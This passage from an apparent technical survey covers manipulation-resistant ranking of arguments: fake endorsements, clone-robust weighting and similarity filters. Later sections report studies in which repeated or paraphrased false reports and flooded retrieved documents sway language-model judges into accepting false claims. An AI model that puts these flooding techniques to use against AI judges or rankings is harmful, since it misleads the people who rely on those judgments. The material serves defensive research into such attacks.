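Prost combines trust with other signals, chosen so that faking one damages another. For an author on a scientific network, the signals include recognition from independent readers, the typical trust level of the author's endorsers, and the share of endorsements that the author returns. The final score is the lowest of the signals.

Suppose an author's score is the lower of two values, 40 points for recognition and 70 for the trust of endorsers. Each fake endorsement adds 2 points to recognition and takes 1 from trust. After ten, both are 60, and any more would lower the score, so the author can gain at most 20 points. If the score were the average, every fake endorsement would add half a point, so the author would always gain by adding another.

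Prost's theorem generalises this example, assuming that manipulation affects the signals linearly. The net gain from manipulation is the rise in the minimum minus the cost of the manipulation. If the signals can be weighted so that no manipulation raises their weighted average by more than it costs, the net gain is at most the gap between the highest and lowest honest signals, which is 30 points in the example. If no such weighting exists, some combination of manipulations raises every signal by more than it costs, and the net gain in the model is unlimited. Taking the minimum relies on conflicts that already exist between the signals. If all the signals come from the same endorsements, one network of fake accounts raises them together.

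In Prost's simulations, the score was the minimum of up to ten such signals, most of which only flag abnormal values. One signal was the trust that short random walks carry from several sets of trusted members. The table shows how far fake endorsements moved an account in the ranking, in percentage points.

| Account and number of fake endorsements | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Established author, 20 | −49.6 | +0.5 |
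| Established author, 400 | −58.5 | +15.8 |
| Newcomer with one strong paper, 20 | −60.0 | +14.6 |
| Newcomer with one strong paper, 400 | −61.8 | +42.0 |

Small attacks can still raise an author's rank. Five machine-generated papers added 0.8 to 3.1 points under the minimum, because an alarm that tolerates a few ignored papers from honest authors must tolerate them from everyone. Large groups can also evade alarms that flag only the most unusual 2% of accounts. Under such alarms, a coalition of 5% of authors still ranked 34 points above honest authors of equal quality. It fell to 27 points below them only when Prost added a fixed limit on returned endorsements.

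This resistance harms honest accounts. The simulation gives each author a hidden quality, and the rank correlation between score and quality was 0.51 under the minimum and 0.62 under the average. Across six scenarios, the correlation was 0.06 to 0.18 lower under the minimum, with the largest drop when recognition was a weak sign of quality. About 7% of honest accounts ranked lower because of an alarm, typically by 35 to 37 points. Honest people with unusual habits, such as fast readers, were 2.7 times as likely as others to drop far enough in rank to need human review.

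Combining the signals with a geometric mean also made every simulated attack unprofitable, and the combined score correlated with quality at 0.57. Prost therefore does not conclude that the minimum is better.

If fake endorsements lower a score, rivals can exploit this. The calculation doesn't depend on who ordered the endorsements, so the owner of R could post obviously fake supporters for H to trigger the alarms and lower H's score. Prost has humans examine accounts that lose ten or more points, which would catch some of these cases but require more work. A rule that gives untrusted nodes no weight avoids the problem, because their endorsements can't raise or lower a score.

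### Bias in the trusted set, and newcomers

Whoever picks the trusted nodes has a lot of power over the result. In the fire graph, an examiner who vets only H's evidence gives R a score of zero, and one who vets a single argument on each side produces a tie. The choice can build the examiner's opinion into the ranking even when every vetted argument is genuine.

Uniform restarts give this power to whoever posts the most nodes, and Cheng and Friedman's theorem rules out a symmetric rule that avoids this. The operator can still keep the choice of trusted nodes open to challenge. Vetting can be limited to whether an argument is genuine, leaving aside whether its conclusion is right. The operator can also publish the trusted set and the score each trusted node contributes, so that critics can recompute the ranking with another set. If a reasonable alternative set changes the order of H and R,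 readers should know that before they rely on the ranking.

Prost proposes five separate sets of trusted members and scores each account by the median of the trust it receives from each set. Someone who captures two sets cannot push this score outside the range given by the other three. A lottery picks the members from across fields and types of institution and replaces a fifth of each set every year. It fills a fifth of the seats from all full members regardless of reputation, because a draw among only the highly reputed could reproduce the preferences of groups that already dominate. Prost has not tested these rules, and they would do little against a bias that all five sets share.

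These defences put newcomers at a disadvantage. When identities are easy to create, a system has to give new ones little trust, or anyone with a bad record could start again under another name. In Prost's simulations, a new account started at about the 27th percentile, and 23% of honest accounts would still have ranked higher with a fresh identity. Starting newcomers higher would tempt more people to abandon their old accounts.

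One compromise is to reserve a small, fixed share of restarts for all unvetted nodes together. Hopcroft and Sheldon's bound then limits how much copies can gain, however many there are. If 5% of restarts go to new nodes in the fire graph and every new node is a copy supporting R, the hitting-time scores are 0.606 for H and 0.244 for R. The reserved share would have to reach one third before copies could bring R level with H. Reserving a share would also give new camera footage a score above zero from the start.

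A system can also separate visibility from score. When Prost reserved 10% of all reading for the least-read papers, the chance that an average newcomer's paper got at least five readers within eight weeks rose from 5% to 51%. Researchers whose work others came to value only after a year took about 71 weeks to reach the middle of the ranking, with or without the extra readers.

A reserved share protects established nodes better than it protects newcomers, who must split it. If someone posts a hundred copies of an argument on the day the camera footage appears, the footage gets 1/101 of the share. Dividing the share by owner would prevent this when the owners are known, as in a debate whose organiser gives each side an equal budget. When the owners are unknown, the operator has to vet the footage quickly or find the copies by their content.

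## Defences that merge or down-weight similar arguments

A ranking that gives weight only to vetted nodes blocks copies, but it gives no weight to new evidence until someone vets it. An alternative is to compare arguments and give similar ones less weight. A designer then has to decide which arguments count as the same, how a program should measure similarity, and whether to merge similar arguments into one node or keep them separate and split the weight among them.

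### What counts as the same argument

Suppose the owner of R has again posted four reworded copies of the petrol-can argument, so R has five supporters and H has three. The table shows which supporters remain if a program merges any two supporters of the same claim that match on a given feature.

| Feature that must match | Supporters left for H | Supporters left for R | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
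| Wording | 3 | 5 | R |
| Conclusion | 1 | 1 | Tie |
| Premises | 3 | 1 | H |
| Underlying evidence | 3 | 1 | H |

Matching arguments by wording misses all four copies, while matching them by conclusion groups far too many together, because every supporter of H concludes that the fire began in the kitchen.

Matching on premises works here, but it requires a definition of when two arguments match. *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (Heldring and Torres, 2026) treats an argument as a set of premises and a conclusion that follows from them. Two arguments are equivalent if they have the same premises, up to logical equivalence, and logically equivalent conclusions. In the paper's example, "John is Susan's brother" and "Susan is John's sister" are the same premise because each is true exactly when the other is. That holds only if we know that John is male and Susan is female, so even this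 simple match requires background knowledge.

Arguments with different premises can still rest on the same evidence. Suppose a newspaper writes that experts place the origin near the stove, and an insurer writes that the cooker area suffered the worst damage. If both relied on the investigator, their claims add nothing to the investigator's report. The odds calculation for independent evidence depends on whether arguments share a source, which often isn't clear from their text.

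### How a program measures similarity

Sentence embedding is the method that takes the least compute. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and a program compares the lists. David, Delobelle and Mailly (2026), in *A Context-Sensitive Multi-Level Similarity Framework for First-Order Logic Arguments*, show how this can fail with the sentences "A dog is teasing a monkey at the zoo" and "A monkey is teasing a dog at the zoo". SBERT, a widely used embedding model, gives the pair a similarity of 0.985 out of 1, while the average human rating is 0.630.

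David and colleagues' own method first has a language model translate each text into logical clauses, such as Tease(dog, monkey). A program then matches each clause to its closest counterpart and takes a weighted average of the matches. This gives 0.628, very close to the human rating. However, they set the weights by hand, with 90% on the teasing clause. Equal weights on the three clauses would give 0.86. They say that their examples are not a formal evaluation.

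Heldring and Torres measure similarity by overlap:

similarity = σ · (shared premises / all premises) + (1 − σ) · (shared consequences / all consequences)

The second fraction compares the consequences of the two conclusions. "The earth is round" has one consequence, itself. "The earth is round and blue" has four consequences, which are that it is round, that it is blue, that it is at least one of these, and that it is both. The two conclusions share one of these four consequences, so the overlap is 0.25. The similarity is 1 only for equivalent arguments.

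If σ is 0.5, two arguments with the same conclusion and no common premise have a similarity of 0.5, as would any two of H's three independent supporters. The links in an argument graph show which claim an argument supports, so a filter can compare only arguments that link to the same claim and score the similarity of their premises alone. This also prevents it from merging "smoke spread from the kitchen to the garage" with "smoke spread from the garage to the kitchen", which support rival claims.

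To apply the formula to ordinary text, Heldring and Torres use a language model to extract the premises and conclusion, and a second model to judge whether one statement entails another. They tested this representation on a two-way classification of 1,137 arguments about doping, vaccines and cryptocurrencies. It scored between 0.842 and 0.884 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, depending on the classifier. An OpenAI text embedding scored between 0.780 and 0.872, and SBERT between 0.670 and 0.781. The test did not measure whether the method finds copies.

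An owner could also pad a copy with extra premises to make it look new. If the original has two premises and the copy adds two more, the premise overlap is only one half. The formal definition forbids premises that the conclusion does not need, but this only helps if the language model that extracts the premises detects the padding.

### Merging nodes

Merging replaces a group of similar arguments with one node that takes over the group's links. In the fire graph, merging undoes the copying by combining the five petrol-can arguments into one, which returns R to its original score of 0.197. Merging also helps when a refuted objection reappears in different words, because a reply that the program linked only to the original then applies to the reworded version too.

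The same transfer is a mistake when arguments are only partly similar. Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues discuss an online debate about immortality in *Gradual Semantics Accounting for Similarity between Arguments*. One participant argues that nobody has lived to 150, so we should not expect to without dramatic medical discoveries. Another argues that everyone in history has died and far fewer people are alive now, so the possibility of immortality keeps shrinking. Someone replies that a possibility approaching zero still isn't zero. This answers the second argument but not clearly the first. If the program merged the two arguments, the reply would count against both.

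Merging also needs a similarity cut-off, and an argument can be similar enough to two others that are not similar enough to each other. If the program merges all arguments connected by a chain of similar pairs, the owner of R could post a few arguments that mention charring, smoke and alarms together. These would link H's three supporters, and the program might then merge them into one.

### Clone-robust weighting

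Sharing weight avoids a cut-off. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, start from a set of items and a distance between every two of them. They had benchmarks in mind, where several similar tasks would otherwise count several times in a model's overall score. A weighting function gives each item a share, and the shares add up to 1. They ask for five properties:

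- Positivity: every item has some weight.
- Symmetry: items that the distances do not distinguish have equal weight.
- Clone fairness: items very close to each other have nearly equal weight.
- Continuity: moving the items slightly changes their weights only slightly.
- Locality: adding a near copy of an item hardly changes the weight of anything farther from that item than a fixed distance α.

One construction draws a region of radius r around each item. Each point in these regions counts as one vote, split equally among the items within distance r. An item's weight is its share of all the votes. Exact copies have the same region and split its votes, while an item far from all the others shares none.

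Suppose four items lie on a line, with the original at 0, two near copies at −0.1 and 0.1, and an unrelated item at 5. With r = 1, each region is an interval of length 2. The regions of the original and its copies together cover −1.1 to 1.1, a length of 2.2. The unrelated item's weight is therefore 2/(2 + 2.2) = 0.476, and the other three share 0.524.

| Item | Equal weights | Overlapping regions | Neighbourhood graphs |
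|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.183 |
| Copy at −0.1 | 0.25 | 0.179 | 0.183 |
| Copy at 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.179 | 0.183 |
| Unrelated item | 0.25 | 0.476 | 0.45 |
| Original and copies together | 0.75 | 0.524 | 0.55 |

The copies have slightly more weight than the original because each copy reaches a strip of length 0.1 that no other item reaches. If the copies were exact, the three items would have a combined share of 0.5. If the owner added a thousand more copies between −0.1 and 0.1, the group's regions would still cover no more than 2.2, so its share could not exceed 0.524. If all items were weighted equally, the group's share would approach 1.

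Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove that this construction has all five properties in Euclidean space, with α = 2r. The properties still allow copies to take weight from similar items nearby. Suppose a rival's argument is at 0 and the owner's is at 0.5, each with half the weight. If the owner adds eight exact copies at 0.5, the rival's share drops to 0.26.

A stricter property would prevent this by keeping a group's total weight constant when copies join it. Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that it conflicts with symmetry and clone fairness. Suppose three items close together share half the total weight. If all three are equally far apart, symmetry gives each a sixth. If two are much closer to each other than to the third, under the stricter property those two count as copies of one item, so they get an eighth each and the third gets a quarter. This remains true as the whole group shrinks towards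 a point, so almost identical items would have very different weights.

The construction has two practical problems. First, it takes a lot of computation, because nobody knows an efficient way to compute the overlaps exactly. A program can estimate them by sampling points, but the sample size that Berriaud and Wattenhofer prove sufficient is about 500 million points per item for 100 items, an error of at most 0.01 and 99% confidence. Second, the regions overlap much less in high dimensions, so a copy adds more weight. Suppose there are two unrelated items, and someone adds a copy of one at distance 0.1 from it. On a line, the combined share of the original and its copy rises from 50% to 51%. In 384 dimensions, the length of SBERT's lists, it rises to about 63%.

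Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, solve both problems with a method that uses only the distances. A program carries out these steps:

1. Choose a radius r and link every two items whose distance is at most r.
2. Put items in the same class if they have exactly the same neighbours, counting each item as its own neighbour.
3. Give every class the same weight and divide it equally within the class.
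4. Repeat for all radii from 0 to α and average the results.

With α = 1, the two copies among the four items on the line do not link to each other at radii below 0.2, so all four items are in separate classes with a weight of 0.25 each. From 0.2 upwards, the original and its copies form one class, and the unrelated item has a weight of 0.5. Its average weight is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.45. The links change only when the radius r passes one of the distances between items, so 100 items require at most 4,951 different graphs.

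Berriaud and colleagues prove an upper bound on the total weight of an item and its copies that does not depend on the number of copies. With all radii counted equally, the bound is the original weight of everything within distance α of the item, plus 2n²ρ/α, where n is the number of items before the copying and ρ is the largest distance from the item to a copy. This bound is often too loose to be useful. In their example, with 26 posts and ρ/α = 0.05, the second term alone is 67.6, but no share can exceed 1.

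The method performs much better than that limit suggests. If an item has no other honest items near it, the four steps imply that copying adds at most 2ρ/α to its share, or 0.1 in the example with 26 posts. In that example an attacker added 20 variants of one post. With equal weights, the post and its variants took close to half of the feed, but with clone-robust weights their share was comparable to that of a few independent posts. The method also reduced the weight of six similar posts from independent users.

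### Sharing weight in a ranking

Clone-robust weights can serve as the reset vector in PageRank. If the five petrol-can arguments share one node's restart probability, H scores 0.378 and R scores 0.197, the same as before the copying. The weights do not remove loops, so circular links would still need separate treatment.

However, sharing weight across the whole graph would allow a new attack. The owner of R could post nine paraphrases of each of H's three supporters and link the paraphrases to an irrelevant claim. Each original would then keep only a tenth of its restarts. On a scale where a full-weight argument with no incoming links scores 1, H would score 1 + 0.85 × 0.3 = 1.255 and R would score 1.85.

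If the program shares weight only among supporters of the same claim, these paraphrases have no effect on H. But the owner could link each paraphrase to H and to nine other claims. The paraphrases would then take nine tenths of the restarts and pass H only a tenth of what they receive. It is safer to let each group contribute only as much to a claim as its strongest member would alone. Copies then cannot add anything to R or take anything from H.

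### Similarity between attackers

Some gradual semantics, which compute an argument's strength from its attackers, reduce the force of similar attackers. *A General Setting for Gradual Semantics Dealing with Similarity* (Amgoud and David, 2021) describes the calculation as adjusting each attacker's strength for its similarity to the others, adding up the adjusted strengths, and using the total to weaken the target.

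In their example, three arguments with strength 1 attack a fourth. Two of the attackers are identical, and the third has similarity α to both, where α here is between 0 and 1. The identical pair counts once and the third attacker counts as 1 − α, so the total is 2 − α. The h-categoriser divides 1 by 1 plus this total, which gives the target a strength of 1/(3 − α). At α = 0.5 this is 0.4, compared with 0.25 if the rule ignores similarity.

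Amgoud and David's rule puts the attackers in order and multiplies each one's strength by 1 minus its highest similarity to any earlier attacker, so only the part that is new counts. The averaging rule from the immortality paper instead adjusts each attacker by comparing it with every other one and averaging the results. The table shows both rules applied to the petrol-can argument when ten copies of one objection attack it and nobody has replied to them.

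| Rule | Ten exact copies | Ten copies with similarity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| h-categoriser, no adjustment | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| Averaging | 0.167 | 0.154 |
| Counting only what is new | 0.5 | 0.345 |

A single objection would leave the argument's score at 0.5. Averaging gives each exact copy half its strength, so ten copies count as five objections. Counting only what is new in each objection gives exact copies no weight, but a near copy with similarity 0.9 still counts as a tenth of an objection. There is no limit on the number of near copies, and a hundred of them lower the score to 0.084. If a ranking treated R's supporters in the same way, 20 copies with similarity 0.9 would bring R level with H. Clone-robust weighting limits what the whole group can gain, so it is safer against someone who can write unlimited copies.

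Amgoud and David require four properties of such rules. Sensitivity to similarity means that an argument does not become weaker if its attackers become more alike. Monotony means that extra attackers unlike the existing ones never strengthen the target. Reinforcement means that a stronger attacker does at least as much damage as a weaker one with the same similarities. Neutrality means that an attacker that has no strength and is unlike the others has no effect.

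None of these guarantees that an exact copy has no effect. Amgoud, Bonzon and colleagues had earlier proposed a property that does, Redundancy Freeness, which requires that an attacker not change the target's score if it adds nothing to the other attackers that are at least as strong. The averaging rule violates this property, and so does a second method, which groups attackers at different levels of similarity. A third method satisfies it by counting only what each attacker adds to all the stronger ones together. In the immortality debate, the claim under attack scores 0.324 if the rule ignores similarity, and 0.394, 0.406 and 0.416 under the three methods.

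Which copy loses its force also matters. Suppose two identical objections have strengths 1 and 0.6. If the weaker one loses its force, the target scores 0.5, as if only the stronger objection existed. If the stronger one loses its force, the target scores 0.625. An argument's owner could therefore protect it by posting a weak copy of the strongest objection. Averaging allows the same manipulation: a copy with strength 0.15 next to an objection with strength 1 raises the target's score from 0.5 to 0.635. Amgoud and colleagues defend averaging for cases where strengths come from users' votes, but anyone who expects manipulation should take the force from the weaker copy.

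Even that choice fails in the same case as the max-based rule, when the program links a reply to the objection it refutes but not to a reworded version of that objection. The unanswered copy is then the stronger of the two and keeps its full force. Merging the two objections avoids this. Merging is therefore better when a reply answers a point the arguments share, and sharing weight is better when it answers a point that only one of them makes.

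### Missed copies

A filter can err by missing paraphrases or by merging independent arguments. In the fire graph, catching two of R's four copies only ties R with H, so the filter must catch at least three to break the tie.

If the filter catches each copy with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it succeeds 95% of the time against a small number of copies. To succeed if the owner writes 20 copies, it can miss at most one, and the chance of that is 39%. With 40 copies, the chance is 8%. An owner who can see which copies pass can also keep rewording the ones that are caught.

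A system can respond to a pattern of copying as well as to individual copies. For example, if the filter has already caught 18 copies that support R, a person should check the other arguments supporting R before the ranking counts them.

### Merging independent evidence

A stricter filter catches more copies but also discards more genuine confirmation. If the filter wrongly merges two of H's supporters, H drops from 3.55c to 2.7c, where c is the score of a node without incoming links. If it merges all three, H ties with R at 1.85c. The evidence favours H by 4 to 1, but a judge who counted each merged group as one argument would calculate odds of 2 to 1 in the first case and even odds in the second.

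Reports of independent evidence often look like copies of each other. Suppose two hospitals run separate trials of a migraine drug, and each reports that attacks fell by half in 200 patients. The reports may use almost the same words, yet each is new evidence. Now suppose one of the trials leads to a press release, an interview with a doctor and a patient's story. These may look quite different, but they all rest on the same trial. A similarity filter would merge the two trial reports and count the three accounts separately. A better embedding would not fix this, because the texts may not contain the information needed to tell whether their evidence is independent.

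A second report's value as evidence depends on whether it would have appeared without the first. In the earlier example of a source that copies half the time, a second favourable report from that source multiplies the odds by 1.25, while an independent one doubles them. On a logarithmic scale, where the effects of independent reports add up, the possibly copied report counts as log 1.25 / log 2 = 0.32 of an independent one. Partial weight is therefore right in principle, but it should depend on how likely the source is to have copied, and similar wording is only suggestive evidence of copying.

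A system can require every argument to name the observation, dataset or witness it relies on, and make arguments that name the same one share weight. Owners may lie or leave the field blank. Putting all arguments with a blank field for a claim in a single group would at least remove the advantage of leaving it blank.

Berriaud and colleagues note that researchers who look for coordinated campaigns now mostly compare accounts instead of single posts, using signs such as shared links, reused images and similar timing. Clone-robust weighting works with any distance measure, so a designer could base the distance on these signs instead of on wording. But people who organise openly around a cause they believe in may leave the same signs, and their arguments would then lose weight too.

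## How reliably AI judges build argument graphs and weigh repetition

Every score calculated so far took the edges of the graph as given. In a large collection, a language model now often draws them by reading two arguments and judging whether one attacks or supports the other, so its mistakes affect the ranking. If a model also reads the arguments and judges the claims, repeated arguments can sway it directly.

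### Scoring attacks pair by pair

GRASP raises an argument's score when other arguments attack its attackers. To test it, Misra and colleagues had five models write 300 debates on 50 motions, such as abolishing the minimum wage. Fifty were pools of 40 arguments that the models wrote independently, and the other 250 were exchanges of 20 arguments between two sides. Six other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Chat, served as judges. Each judge ranked the arguments in a debate directly and also gave every ordered pair an attack score, and GRASP computed a second ranking from those scores.

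When the judges ranked arguments directly, Kendall's τ between their rankings averaged 0.34 for the pools and 0.31 for the exchanges. With GRASP, it averaged 0.62 and 0.63. If there are no ties, two judges using GRASP ordered about 81% of argument pairs the same way, up from about two thirds with direct ranking. Giving the direct judges a written definition of a well-defended argument raised τ to 0.39 on the pools but lowered it to 0.06 on the exchanges. GRASP improved agreement less at the top of the ranking, where two judges shared about half of their top three arguments, compared with about 40% under direct ranking. It therefore helps less if a person reads only the best few.

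These figures measure consistency. The best evidence on accuracy is a small check on human-written arguments from iDebate, a site whose editors pair each point with a counterpoint. Across 12 pages with 152 such pairs, the judge models gave the paired counterpoint an average attack score of 0.76 against its point, compared with 0.38 for the other arguments on the page. The paired counterpoint was the strongest attacker in 23% of cases. Random guessing would pick it about 4% of the time, since a page had about 25 arguments.

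The scores therefore help identify which argument answers which, but they also give a lot of attack weight to other arguments. On an average page, 23 other arguments at 0.38 each add up to 8.9, about twelve times the weight of the counterpoint. Some of this weight is justified, because arguments on opposite sides of a motion do conflict. But if all attackers are equally strong, two copies of an average argument weigh as much against a point as the counterpoint that an editor wrote to answer it.

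Pairwise scoring also gets expensive quickly. Forty arguments require 1,560 scores, and a debater who adds 100 copies raises that to 19,460.

### Agreement between judges

Judges can agree closely and still rank arguments wrongly. They would agree perfectly, for example, if they all sorted arguments by word count. Part of GRASP's gain probably comes from averaging. Each argument in a pool receives 39 attack scores, so mistakes that vary from pair to pair largely cancel, but mistakes that all the judges share do not. According to a theorem in *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026), if agents all work from the same fixed representation of the items, no statistic of their outputs can distinguish a right consensus from a wrong one. Juries formed by polling one model many times have a similar weakness. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that these juries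 add little when their errors are correlated.

Agreement between judges also does not show that a ranking resists copying. If six judges all drew the fire graph correctly, their PageRank rankings would agree perfectly with each other both before and after someone posted four copies of the petrol-can argument, even though the copies reverse the order of H and R.

Misra and colleagues also compared GRASP with people's votes on which side of an online debate was more convincing. In 5,717 debates, the side with the higher total score won 49.3% of the time, and the correlation between the score difference and the voting margin was −0.009. They conclude that GRASP measures how well arguments withstand the attacks in a graph, not how persuasive they are. The test only weakly supports that conclusion, because RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model than the six judges, built these graphs by detecting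 contradictions. Four simpler rules also did no better than 51% on the same graphs, so the graphs may have held little information for any rule to use.

### Ranking arguments from the text alone

A system could skip the graph and let a model infer the relations while it reads. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, using debates with known argument graphs. They gave the models only the text of the arguments, in their original order, and had them rank the arguments. They then compared these rankings with the ones that QuAD, a gradual semantics with both attack and support edges, computes from the full graphs. The debates were three acts of the jury-room play *Twelve Angry Men*, with 39, 33 and 11 arguments, and 19 debates from the site DebatePedia, with 13 on average.

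The test covered GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B. With a plain instruction, their average τ was 0.09 on DebatePedia and 0.08 on the play, barely better than chance. Three worked examples with step-by-step analysis raised the averages to 0.42 and 0.26.

Longer debates were harder. With the worked examples, τ was 0.35 on the act with 11 arguments, and 0.19 and 0.25 on the acts with 33 and 39.

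The order of the arguments also mattered, although the QuAD ranking depends only on the edges. When Sanayei and colleagues shuffled the arguments without changing the graph, Llama 3 70B's τ with worked examples fell from 0.40 to 0.30 on DebatePedia and from 0.25 to 0.14 on the play. The model had apparently used the original order to infer which argument answered which. GRASP avoids this problem because its judges see only two arguments at a time.

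Argument length also affected the result. Under the plain instruction, τ was 0.38 within the shortest quarter of arguments and 0.08 within the third quarter. With worked examples, τ was between 0.61 and 0.67 in every quarter. Position still affected τ with the examples, which was 0.29 within the earliest quarter of arguments and 0.71 within the next.

The researchers also asked the models to list the edges. In the best setting on DebatePedia, 71% of the listed edges were correct and the models found 71% of the true ones. On the play, the best figures were 56% and 63%. At 71%, a model would make about one mistake on the fire graph's four edges. If it attached one of H's three supporters to R instead, H and R would tie at 2.7c, where c is the score of a node without incoming links.

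All these models date from 2024, and larger ones did better (τ on DebatePedia with worked examples was 0.35 for Llama 3 8B and 0.49 for Llama 3.1 405B), so current models would probably score higher. Higher scores would not help against copies, because QuAD counts every attacker and supporter, and a model that matched it perfectly would count the copies too.

### Repeated and reworded claims

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured how repetition affects models that judge claims directly. They used 80 false claims about invented people, so the models could not rely on prior knowledge. Each model saw a claim either alone or with news reports from invented outlets, and answered whether it was true. Without a report, no model accepted more than 1% of the claims. The table shows the share each model accepted with reports.

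| Judge | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

The two small models accepted claims much more often when given three copies of a report instead of one, but they accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. For the two Gemini models, the increase from one copy to three was not statistically significant, and Flash had little room to rise because it already accepted most claims backed by a single report.

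Gemini 2.5 Pro reacted more to rewording than to exact copying. The names on the reports also mattered, at least for the small models. When a single outlet supplied all three copies, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. These judges give the same text more weight when it appears under different names, which is how Sybil arguments work in a graph.

Knowing the relevant facts gives a judge some protection against repeated false reports. When false claims contradicted familiar facts, phi4 and the Gemini models accepted 6 to 7% of them without reports and 16 to 31% with three copies of a report. But many disputes concern facts that a judge cannot check from memory, and the results for invented claims are a better guide to those.

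Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, found a similar effect of rewording in retrieved documents, the web pages that a search tool passes to a model before it answers. The dataset has 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 documents. Naphade gave four models documents that all opposed their initial answer. Distinct documents reversed the answer in 63 to 68% of cases, depending on the model, and paraphrases of a single document did so in 70 to 77%. However, when answers did change, it took an average of 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases but only 1.3 to 1.5 distinct documents, so the higher reversal rate does not mean that each paraphrase had more force.

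An auditor cannot reliably find the problem by asking the model. When Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which document had most influenced its answer, it named the right one for 26% of the questions.

Repetition can also outweigh a source's reputation. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, had 13 open-weight models choose between two conflicting facts about a fictional person, building or event, each attributed to an invented source. The models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users, but repeating the less credible source's version could reverse the preference.

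Other experiments found weaker effects. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) compared ratings of repeated and new statements in simulated social media. Qwen2.5-7B rated repeated statements 1.0 points more true, but also more important and more interesting, so it may have favoured familiar text in general. Repetition had no significant effect on GPT-5-nano's truth ratings. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in most models, repeating a message exactly adds much less than the effect of a single message would predict. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which duplicates and paraphrases hardly improved the accuracy of answers, but diverse documents improved it a lot. That is compatible with Naphade's result, because a repeated document can change an answer without making it correct.

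The results conflict less than they seem to. Many models discount identical text, and repetition has larger effects when the model is small, the repeated text is paraphrased, or the model cannot check the claim.

### Notes, instructions and filters

The simplest remedy is to add a note telling the judge that reports share a source. This worked completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro and hardly at all for the two small models (last column of the table). It worked less well when the wording differed. When told that three reports were rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro still accepted 36% of the claims, and the other three models accepted between 57% and 99%. Someone also has to know about the shared source to write the note.

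A general instruction to count each source once needs less knowledge, but it can make a good judge worse. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested this instruction on 2,976 artificial cases in which two sources each sent three reports about a yes-or-no fact. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. The correlation between errors in the same source's reports varied across cases and was given in the prompt, so the correct probability could be calculated exactly for every case.

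When three reports from one source agree, they count as three reports if their errors are independent, 1.7 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, 1.3 if the correlation is 0.6, and one if the reports are identical. Starting from even odds, three independent reports raise the probability that the claim is true to 86%, but a judge who counts them as one report reaches only 65%.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without any instruction when the reports' errors were independent. When told to count each source once, both models followed the rule in all 744 cases, and their typical error rose to about 21 percentage points. GPT-6 Luna followed it in only 165 cases and became slightly more accurate. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the reports were independent and more accurate when they were identical. Whether the instruction helps therefore depends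 on the model and on how much the reports share errors, which the operator of a ranking seldom knows.

Shao and colleagues also cite *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) for the finding that a model can recognise cues about where reports come from and still fail to use them.

A filter can instead remove copies before the judge reads anything. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into a stream of 15,084 real news articles, then used programs to group copies and pass one report from each group to the judge. This reduced the share of false claims that phi4 accepted from 57–67% to 9% when the false reports were plain copies, 14% when they were rewrites, and 34% when the rewrites contained invented details. Phi4 also accepted 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims. Llama 3.2's acceptance of false claims fell by a similar amount, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points.

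The filter needs two detectors. One compares wording, and in a separate test it linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of 600 rewrites by three language models. The other checks whether a report names people, places or organisations that an earlier similar report did not. This check separated the models' rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, but in real news it recognised only 17% of the articles that derived from the same source as another article. Neither detector can catch outlets that agree on a false claim and write it up separately.

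Fine-tuning can reduce a model's bias towards repeated information. Schuster and colleagues cut this bias by up to 79.2%, while the models kept at least 72.5% of their original preferences between sources.

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) instructs a judge model to group cited sources by where their evidence first came from, and to pass an answer only if it rests on at least two separate origins. Reposts of one press release count as one origin, but separate measurements count separately. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) calls a rule for combining reports resistant if adding a report with no new information doesn't change the result. The definition depends on what the rule can observe besides the reports, such as authenticated records of their origin.

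### Panels of AI judges

Using several judges does not reliably solve the problem, because the judges may share evidence or errors. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports that groups of agents reading one shared feed accepted rumours more than half the time, even when a judge with access to the original material reviewed the case.

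Carro and colleagues had AI judges discuss debates they had read. In panels of three judges all running on Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority changed its answer 25.1% of the time, and a judge in the majority 8.2%. Minority judges abandoned correct answers 25.8% of the time and corrected wrong ones 17.7% of the time. Panels of seven judges on a mix of models improved from 58.3% to 64.3% during the discussion, while panels of seven on a single model fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%. Three judges on one model thus resemble three copies of an argument, because their agreement adds little but can still pull a dissenter towards the majority.

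### Human judges

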